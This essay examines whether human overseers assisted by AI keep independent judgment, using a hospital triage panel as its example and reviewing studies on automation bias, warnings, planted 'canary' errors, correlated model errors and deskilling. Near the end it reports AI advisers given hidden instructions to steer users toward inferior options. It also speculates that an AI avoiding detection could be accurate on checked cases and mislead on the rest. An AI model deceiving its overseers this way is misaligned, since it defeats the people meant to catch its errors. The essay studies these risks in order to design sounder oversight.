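KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This late registration is a reason for extra caution about the borderline results, but it could hardly explain a 72-point effect.

Afterwards the analysts could mostly recall correctly what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They need not have been dishonest, since someone who accepts a good argument has some claim to its conclusion. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. But most of them would apparently have defended the opposite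 choice if the coin had landed the other way.

A hospital that tests its physician's independence by asking for her reasons may miss the AI assistant's influence. Her reasons may be good, and she may sincerely regard them as her own, even though the assistant supplied them. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

### Fewer flaws and less independence

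Some of the trial's results favour assistance. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The coin flips don't support this comparison as they do the others, because they decided only what the agent favoured. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent. Unless people were separately assigned at random to work unaided, the aided and unaided groups may have differed in skill or effort. I doubt such differences explain the whole 49-point gap, but they could explain part of it.

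If most of the gap is real, it matters greatly for oversight. Two unaided analysts whose flaws were unrelated would both produce seriously flawed work 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), while a single assisted analyst would do so 6% of the time. If a hospital banned assistants to protect its analysts' independence, more than half of their work would be seriously flawed.

Both options were defensible in each of the four analytical decisions, so following the agent was not a mistake in that sense. But a choice between defensible options can still decide the outcome. In the earlier example, the ranking system put 1.5% of all dangerously ill patients in the bottom third of the queue, but 4% of those over 80 and just under 0.9% of the rest. Suppose the patients' assembly had asked only for an average of at most 2%. The system passes with an average of 1.5% if every patient counts equally, but fails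 with an average of 2.4% if the two age groups count equally. An assistant that always preferred the first method would have determined that the system passed, without making any error.

The effect grows when several overseers use the same assistant. In the trial, separate coin flips set each agent's preferences, so these differed from one analyst to the next. Copies of one commercial model are more likely to favour the same option. Suppose five analysts, each equally likely to choose either of two options on their own, all use such a model and each follows it 86% of the time. They will be unanimous on 47% of decisions, compared with about 6% if they judged independently. Their choices would have a correlation of about 0.52 (0.72 squared), so by the formula for correlated overseers the five would count as only 1.6 independent ones. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers also worry that teams sharing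 a model could reach a false consensus and that reviews of AI safety could become less independent.

### Physicians with a failing classifier

The AI in the farming trial gave no wrong answers for people to catch. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI gives more and more wrong answers. The researchers asked 48 physicians, including 18 in their final year of medical school, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and showed them an AI classifier's answer for each. They told the physicians that the classifier had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with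 a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a serious malfunction.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened first, gave their own verdict and said how confident they were, and could revise their verdict after seeing the AI's. Researchers call the second arrangement cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they get advice.

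The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They resisted the AI to some extent, since from the second block onwards they were right more often than it was. But they were right less often than physicians who had not yet seen its output, whose accuracy stayed roughly the same throughout.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and each case had only two possible answers, so a physician could be right only by rejecting the AI's verdict. The 58% figure therefore means that physicians accepted wrong verdicts 42% of the time. In that block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%, although Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the group that judged first would do better.

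They tentatively suggest that the physicians began to doubt themselves. In the group that judged first, physicians became less confident in their unaided verdicts as the AI got worse, though those verdicts were no less accurate than before. A physician who believes that the AI is 96% accurate may decide, when it repeatedly contradicts her, that her own judgment is failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

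The two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment. Their difference in the last block comes from 24 people in each group, and the mismatched pictures may have caused some of it. The trial still shows that a person can form a correct view of her own and then abandon it, though it doesn't show that judging first is harmful in general. The nurse wants to form his own view before he sees the assistant's, but that would not be enough to protect him.

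### Grades with an AI label

In both trials, people could see what the AI had concluded, so its arguments or its record may have swayed them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of believing that a judgment came from AI. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, 1,300 teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some believed that an AI had given the grade, and others that another teacher had.

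Teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. The "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger when the grade was labelled as an AI's. This is a relative increase, so if teachers left ten marks of unfairness in place when reviewing a colleague's harsh grade, they would leave about twelve when the grade appeared to be an AI's. The effect is moderate, but only the label can account for it, because the work and the grade were the same in both cases.

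Labelling advice as an AI's can make people more likely to follow it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players studied a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Of the players who had judged that their partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged them to. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as an expert's.

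Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports that one of the grading researchers said people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it. An institution could run a similar test cheaply. The hospital could show its staff the same doubtful rankings, sometimes labelled as the system's and sometimes as a colleague's, and compare how often they object in each case.

### Ignoring good advice

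People can also trust an AI too little. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so the physicians would have done better by copying it. By the end of the experiment, the same physicians trusted it too much.

In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart scans with and without an AI that helps detect a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. None consistently accepted its guidance. Those who accepted more of it generally improved more, and two of the five improved significantly. For the group, the probability of rating a patient with the condition above one without it rose only from 86.5% to 88.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

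Outside the laboratory, neglect can simply mean not using the device. A large trial in British primary care gave clinics an AI stethoscope that helps detect heart disease. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the clinics did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall, mainly because many doctors did not use the stethoscope consistently. Doctors who used it as intended made more diagnoses and made them sooner, but they may also have been more attentive in other ways.

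People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still performs better than they do. This kind of neglect is called algorithm aversion. It complicates attempts to reduce deference by showing overseers the AI's failures. If the hospital shows its staff a dozen bad rankings, they may get better at catching errors, or they may start to object to everything.

### What decides which error people make

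Whether someone follows an AI that disagrees with her depends on how confident she is in her own answer and how confident she thinks she needs to be. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, 61 cardiologists estimated how confident they would want to be in their own diagnosis before taking no further action when an AI disagreed. The average was 69% if they had diagnosed coronary artery disease and the AI had not, and 65% if the AI had diagnosed it and they had not.

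The right threshold depends on the AI. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the cardiologist is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the cardiologist is:

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

This is more than a half whenever *p* is greater than *q*. She should therefore keep her answer if she is more likely than the AI to be right on that kind of case, and her threshold should equal the AI's accuracy.

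A person who uses a fixed confidence threshold to decide when to defer will defer too little to an accurate AI and too much to an inaccurate one. Suppose a cardiologist keeps her own answer only when she is at least 69% sure of it. If she is 80% sure and the AI is right 90% of the time, she keeps an answer that she should give up. If she is 60% sure and the AI is right half the time, she gives up an answer that she should keep. (In practice she could also order another test, which is often the best response to a disagreement.) The heart-sound trial has the same pattern. The physicians trusted the AI less as it deteriorated, but their trust fell by much less than its accuracy.

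The first question about an overseer is whether she knows how accurate the AI is on the kind of case in front of her. A figure from last year's validation may mislead her, as it did the physicians. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review which found that people over-rely more on an automated aid when it recommends a specific action than when it only supports their analysis. Similarly, workers in the Google DeepMind study caught more of the AI's errors when they saw its evidence without its verdict. Time pressure, workload and accountability also affect how people respond to the AI's advice.

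Some deference has little to do with trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour well but still preferred to use them, because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of making a decision. They also describe physicians who hesitate to prescribe against the advice of a system called NarxCare because it might flag them as overprescribers. If the hospital requires nurses to write an explanation only when they change a ranking, they will accept more rankings, whatever they believe about the system.

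### Whether expertise protects

There is some evidence that knowledgeable overseers are less prone to defer to AI, which would make the competence position safer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to finish less so that they could break the task into parts and examine the agent's work.

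Anthropic likewise reports that people who know the subject they are working on succeed more often with Claude Code and recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Coding skill did not have the same effect. If oversight works similarly, a nurse who knows how heart attacks present in old age may get more from an assistant than an engineer who knows how the assistant works.

Other studies found no such protection. In the farming trial, none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or low trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial. The cardiologists' thresholds were unrelated to their years in practice or the number of scans they read each month.

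*Doctors vs. Algorithms* tested whether physicians could learn from experience that an AI was wrong. The AI classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment, but the treatment worked equally well for everybody in one experiment and for nobody in another. The physicians could see which patients recovered, but most kept believing the classification. They gave the treatment more often to the patients the AI had marked as sensitive and judged it more effective for them. Members of the public had done the same in an earlier study.

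Results also vary with the kind of mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a mammogram study in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. But they cite another study in which experienced pilots were more likely than less experienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged.

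These findings are easier to reconcile if expertise gives people the ability to check an AI but not always a reason to do so. Iqbal's experts had to take the task apart, which exposed the agent's mistakes. The physicians listening to heart sounds had no similar way to examine the classifier's output; they could only listen again and decide whether to trust it over their own judgment. On the farming decisions, an expert's knowledge may have made the agent's case easier to accept, because she could see that the option it favoured was reasonable. The hospital should therefore be wary of giving the physician extra weight on the assumption that her training protects her from the assistant's influence, since it may protect her when she opens the records but do very little when she reads the summary.

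### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that how much an overseer is to blame for following an AI into a bad decision depends on what she did with the evidence against the AI's answer. In a flight simulator, pilots using an automated checklist got an instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted it, 75% of them obeyed, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist. Some of the pilots who obeyed may never have looked at the instruments, while others may have seen the contradiction and obeyed anyway.

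The pilot who never looked shows *weak* automation bias, which means following an automated cue, or the absence of one, without checking available evidence that contradicts it. The pilot who looked shows *strong* automation bias, which means following the cue despite having paid attention to that evidence.

Weak automation bias is normally negligence, because the person should have checked and, by not checking, exposed others to an avoidable risk. The physician would be negligent if she relied on the assistant's summary alone. But an error counts as automation bias only if the evidence was accessible, meaning that someone trained for the job could find and recognise it with proper effort. A nurse who has twenty seconds to confirm each ranking can't reasonably check anything, so on this account his errors are not automation bias, and the blame lies mainly with whoever set his workload.

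Jovchevski and colleagues regard strong automation bias as a form of deference in which a person treats the system's judgment as more authoritative than her own because it is the system's. She has looked at the evidence, so the bias is not carelessness. They give the example of an experiment in which 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the pathologists dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's. They became more accurate in 29 of these cases and less accurate in 38. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

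Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. This is their reply to a possible objection that some of those pathologists were simply unsure of themselves, and that an unsure person acts rationally when she trusts a system with a good record. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. He defers to an AI that rates her as high-risk, although he knows its data contained few people with incomes like hers. His low confidence doesn't excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case.

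That is convincing for the loan officer but less so for the pathologists. They may have reasoned the same way in the 29 switches that helped as in the 38 that did harm, and nobody could have told the two kinds apart beforehand. We can call the harmful switches biased only if we know that the pathologists had some sign that the AI was unreliable on those samples. Jovchevski and colleagues partly accept this. They say that deferring mistakenly once proves little, but that someone who keeps deferring while the AI's errors accumulate has stopped revising her beliefs as a rational person would.

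Jovchevski and colleagues' main moral complaint is that an overseer who defers to an AI can't give reasons specific to the case. For example, a radiologist might see that a lump in a patient's lung has the jagged edge typical of cancer, and know that the patient smokes heavily, but send him home because the system called the lump benign. If the patient asks why, the radiologist can only say that the system is usually right. That is a reason to trust the system, but it isn't about this patient's lung. People who require a human in the loop want someone to consider the patient's own case, so a radiologist who defers like this defeats the purpose of the requirement. Jovchevski and colleagues think this can be morally worse than openly letting a machine decide. I find that plausible when the patient believes a person has judged his case, because he then has a false assurance as well as a wrong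 diagnosis.

Institutions share the blame for individuals' overtrust when they present AI outputs as objective, discourage disagreement and let people's skills decline. However, deference can be right when a system reliably outperforms people on a task that people can't verify.

The analysts in the farming trial fit neither category. Automation bias requires evidence that the automated answer is wrong, and both options were defensible. They deferred to the agent, but nobody could fairly blame them for the option they chose. One could still criticise them for leaving the agent out of their explanations, because a reader who doesn't know that an agent influenced five reports may mistake their agreement for five independent opinions.

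### Overseeing more capable AI

No participant in these experiments used one AI to oversee another. The physicians judged the verdicts of the AI advising them, and the analysts shared a task with their agent. The trials are therefore evidence about how often people defer, but not about how often an assistant makes the same errors as a separate system under review. The risk to a panel depends on both.

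The researchers also made errors common. Across all 40 heart sounds the classifier was wrong half the time, and most of the physicians still didn't mention a decline. A deployed system might make one dangerous error in a thousand cases, after months in which its overseer has found nothing. I expect that overseer to be less alert than the physicians, but an hour-long experiment can't confirm this or measure how much skill she would lose over those months. However, nobody's farm or patient depended on these answers, and people may check more carefully when someone could die.

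A bigger gap is that the agent in the farming trial argued honestly for reasonable options, which an advanced AI with its own aims might not do. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and one of these also used established influence techniques. With these two advisers, the odds that people would prefer the inferior option were roughly five to eight times as high. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called them helpful.

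The participants were consumers who weren't told to look for deception, and the researchers chose the advisers' aims. A trained overseer who was suspicious of her assistant might do better. But an AI trying to avoid detection could also adapt to her, which an experiment with a fixed script can't reproduce. It could be accurate on every case she was likely to check and mislead her on the rest.

As AI systems surpass their overseers, researchers will also lose access to the correct answers that most of these studies relied on. The teachers' experiment worked because somebody knew the right grade. If nobody can tell whether an AI's safety analysis is correct, nobody can count the errors its overseers missed. The coin-flip design still works because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A developer could randomly vary which of two defensible conclusions an assistant favours and see whether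 the overseers' verdicts follow. If they nearly always do, the overseers are adding little judgment of their own, even if every verdict is right.

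## Can an assisted overseer be kept independent?

If good design can stop the physician from deferring to her assistant, she can use it and still act as a check on the ranking system. Otherwise, the nurse adds more to the panel than his score reflects, because he may catch errors that everyone with an assistant misses. In the earlier arithmetic, when the assistant shared all of the system's errors, an unassisted partner was the better choice once *c*, the chance of deferring, exceeded about 6%. So a remedy has to bring *c* down to roughly that level, far below the levels in recent experiments, or supply an assistant whose errors differ from the system's.

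### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

The easiest remedy to apply is a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled each of 60 images as positive or negative. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI. The table shows how often they misjudged images with the mix that the AI got wrong.

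| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% of its advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% of its advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
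| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told the AI's error rate made fewer mistakes than those told nothing. The difference was clear only in the second half of the assisted phase, when the uninformed students were following the AI more. Presenting the same record as a success rate had no clear effect. In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, a general warning worked.

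The third experiment, with 243 people, was less encouraging. The same warning made no clear difference while the AI was on, and warned participants made eight times as many errors as people without AI. If we treat the unassisted error rate of 4% as *m* in the earlier formula, *c* was about 29% with the warning and 32% without it.

About 85% of the warned group said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at 20%, close to the true 17%. People can apparently know how often an AI is wrong and still follow it when it makes a mistake.

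Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people stop repeating the AI's mistake once the AI was off, because the warned group then no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group still did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment is weak evidence that the warning helped.

The participants were lay people doing a simple task for about a quarter of an hour, and a physician might take a warning more seriously. A warning is also easy to give, and in the first experiment it didn't make people worse on the images the AI got right. The hospital should give one, worded as an error rate, but it shouldn't treat the physician as independent just because she has read it.

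### Recording a judgment first

If the physician gives her own verdict before she sees the assistant's, she can't start from its answer. The best-known evidence for this remedy is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that cognitive forcing of this kind reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in tasks with a single decision. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome, so staff at the end of a night shift might well look for ways around them.

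Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three techniques of this kind failed there to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found such techniques made automation bias worse. In the heart-sound trial, the physicians who judged first did no better than the others.

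What a prompt asks reviewers to do seems to matter. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort, and doing both was no better. However, participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a hospital that chose its safeguards by staff preference could pick the less effective one.

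All these studies test whether judging first improves the final answer. The hospital could also record both the physician's unaided verdict and her assisted one, and send the case to another reader if she objects in either. Her first view would then count even if the assistant changed her mind. The heart-sound trial suggests this could work, at least over a short period, because the physicians' first verdicts did not become less accurate as the AI got worse. This arrangement would take more of her time and produce more false alarms. It also depends on the AI not influencing her first verdicts, and some people in the tissue experiments kept repeating the AI's mistake when they no longer had its help.

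### Making the best case for each side

The physician can defer to an assistant that recommends one answer. If the assistant instead makes the best case for deploying the ranking system and the best case for rejecting it, she has to choose for herself. An agent that had done this in the farming trial would have given the analysts no single preference to follow.

Debate helped people in some of the earlier experiments but not in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. Five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* cites, may explain the difference, since they found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Two opposing briefs are therefore more likely to help if each argument points to a patient record that the physician can open and read in a minute.

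This remedy requires extra reading. If one model writes both briefs, any fact it misses will also be absent from both, however well they are formatted. A skilful case for a plainly wrong answer can also make an easy question look open.

### Planting known errors

A hospital can measure vigilance by putting known errors into the AI's output and recording which ones the overseer catches. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these errors "canaries". Missed canaries can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The method works even when the overseer doesn't realise that her attention has slipped. But their position paper proposes canaries for AI agents without testing whether the canaries make anyone more vigilant.

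If the assistant flags every planted error, a physician who only repeats its warnings will get a perfect score. To measure her independence, the hospital should first run the assistant on the candidate errors and plant only those it misses. It also needs many of them, because if she catches 20 out of 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. The hospital could pool its staff's results to compare two ways of working within a fairly short time, but it would need months to judge one person.

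Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or an overseer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, including appraisals. People also adapt to being measured, so staff who know about the canaries may learn what planted errors look like and look for those instead of real ones. In a live emergency department, someone must also remove each planted error before it delays a patient.

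### An assistant from another developer

The nurse distrusted the assistant partly because it ran on a model from the company that built the ranking system. An assistant built on a rival company's model would remove that objection. It might also make different mistakes, but recent measurements suggest the difference would be smaller than one might hope.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Having the same developer raised this agreement by only about two to seven percentage points, after adjustment for other characteristics. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so errors could become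 more correlated as models improve.

Studies from 2026 found similar patterns in other tasks:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.
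- The nine models that Kohli found to be worth about two independent votes came from seven model families. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli also calculated that human annotators amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three main sets of questions. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had said, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

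Even a real fall in correlation may do little to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same claims, and looked at how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is:

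*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose two assistants each pass 20% of the ranking system's dangerous errors. If the correlation between their mistakes, ρ, is 0.36, then 9.8% of the errors get past both. Choosing assistants from different families might lower ρ to 0.26, the drop Gorbett and colleagues found with one method of reading the models' internal activity. Then 8.2% would get past both, still twice the 4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Replacing one assistant with a model that passes only 10% of errors would help more, lowering the figure to 6.3% even with ρ at 0.36. In the actual data, mixing families made hardly any difference. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in pairs from different families, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% in pairs from the same family, depending on the method.

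Shared failure also depends on the form of the question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that, on some multiple-choice tests, there were almost no questions that all of them got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the science questions from one of these tests, every model failed on some of the same questions, and no method of choosing among their answers could produce a correct one. An overseer's work is more like the written test, because nobody gives her a list of possible faults.

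For the panel, then, different assistants should help without restoring independence. In the earlier example, five analysts who each followed the same model 86% of the time counted as only 1.6 independent ones. If they used five different models whose preferences had a correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's nine judges on one dataset, they would count as about 2.8. At the forecasters' 0.77, they would count as 1.9. (This assumes that models' preferences are as closely related as their errors, and that the analysts' own judgments are unrelated.)

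Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The hospital could ask two assistants whether patient A is more urgent than patient B, and separately whether B is more urgent than A. If both assistants say yes both times, they share an error. The check misses consistent errors, so two assistants that always ranked the frail patient lower would pass it.

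Using a second developer also adds a contract and gives another company access to patient records. The new assistant may be worth paying for, particularly if it is more accurate, but the hospital should test both products on its own cases before counting them as separate opinions.

### How oversight may wear down the overseer

An arrangement that keeps the physician independent in her first week may not do so after a year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are writing about AI agents, which carry out many steps on a person's behalf and ask for approval along the way. The person has to follow plans and actions that come quickly, and after enough requests she starts to approve them without paying close attention. The agent also searches for and weighs the evidence, which used to keep her in practice, so she is poorly prepared to notice when it fails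 in an unusual way. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is when she has to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired overseer who approves anything fluent will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make the next overseer less careful.

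Some object that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as it works, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This explains why adapting could be harder, but it doesn't show that skills are declining. Much of the evidence offered for a decline comes from users' own reports and from studies of other kinds of automation.

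Their remedies include regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The World Economic Forum commentary on oversight compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. If the assistant improves the physician's decisions, her patients get worse decisions when she works without it. She could avoid this by practising on old cases.

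### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began in late 2021 to use an AI that highlights possible growths. Whether the AI was on depended on the date of the procedure. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

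The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in roughly the three months after. The fall of six percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

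However, nobody randomly assigned the endoscopists to work with AI, so something else may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. A busier clinic with different patients might find fewer adenomas even if its doctors were as skilled as before. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas.

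Other results also leave room for doubt. After they started using AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with it, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only this study, and treats it as an early signal. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not detect such a loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced endoscopists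 found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced ones, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's rate after removal differed statistically significantly from its rate before AI, though the trial can't rule out a modest decline.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, AI may have weakened the Polish doctors' attention more than their knowledge, and attention would be easier to recover. But an assisted overseer still has the AI, so she is in the Polish doctors' position.

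Longer exposure may not be harmful either. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which endoscopists' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But endoscopists also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

### Do people who refuse AI keep their skills?

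If assistants do erode skill, the nurse may become more valuable every year, as one of the few people who can still judge a case alone. None of these studies tested this, because none followed people who refused AI while their colleagues used it. The closest comparison is the last phase of Vicente and Matute's third experiment, in which people who had never had the AI made errors on 6% of the critical images and people who had used it without a warning made errors on 24%. But the researchers had assigned the first group to work without the AI, and the whole experiment took minutes.

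People who refuse an assistant may also have been different from the start. Someone confident in his own judgment has less reason to want an assistant, so a nurse who still performs well two years after refusing one might also have performed well with one. And refusing protects only the skills people keep using. Once the hospital deploys the ranking system, it will do the first sorting of patients for everyone, including the nurse. He may still read records critically but lose his ability to judge who in a crowded waiting room needs care first, unless he spends some shifts doing triage by hand. A physician who worked those shifts too might keep the same skill while using an assistant for the rest of the week.

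### A trial of mixed panels

A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning experienced triage staff to four kinds of pair: two people with the same assistant, two with assistants from different developers, two with no assistant, and one person with an assistant and one without. Each pair would review the ranking system's output for six months, and either member could send a case to another reader. Assisted members would get a warning about errors and record a first verdict, so the trial would test assistance with reasonable safeguards.

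The researchers would plant dangerous errors throughout, some that the assistants catch and some that they miss. They would also count false alarms. Once a month, everyone would judge a set of old cases unaided, which would show whether their own skill was changing. Before assigning anyone, the researchers should ask who would refuse an assistant, and follow those people as a separate group. Comparing them with staff assigned to work unaided would help separate the effect of working without an assistant from the effect of being the kind of person who refuses one.

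The number of planted errors needed would depend on how often people defer. In the earlier table, a pair of assisted overseers missed 28% of errors at *c* = 0.25, and a mixed pair missed 16%. About 180 planted errors for each kind of pair would usually be enough to detect that difference. At *c* = 0.1, where the gap is much smaller, it would take about 3,000. These figures treat each error as a separate test, but errors reviewed by the same pair are not separate tests, so the real numbers would have to be higher. Several hospitals would probably have to take part.

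If the assisted pairs catch as many of the errors that their assistants missed as the mixed pairs do, and still do so in the sixth month, then assisted overseers can be kept independent by design, at least for triage, and the hospital doesn't need to reserve a place for someone without an assistant for the sake of accuracy. If the mixed pairs stay ahead at a similar rate of false alarms, the unassisted members are contributing something that their individual scores don't measure, and the hospital should protect their posts even if they score lower alone. But if everyone's unaided skill falls, including among people without assistants, the ranking system itself is the likelier cause, and the hospital would need to have humans keep doing some of the triage, whoever sits on the panel.
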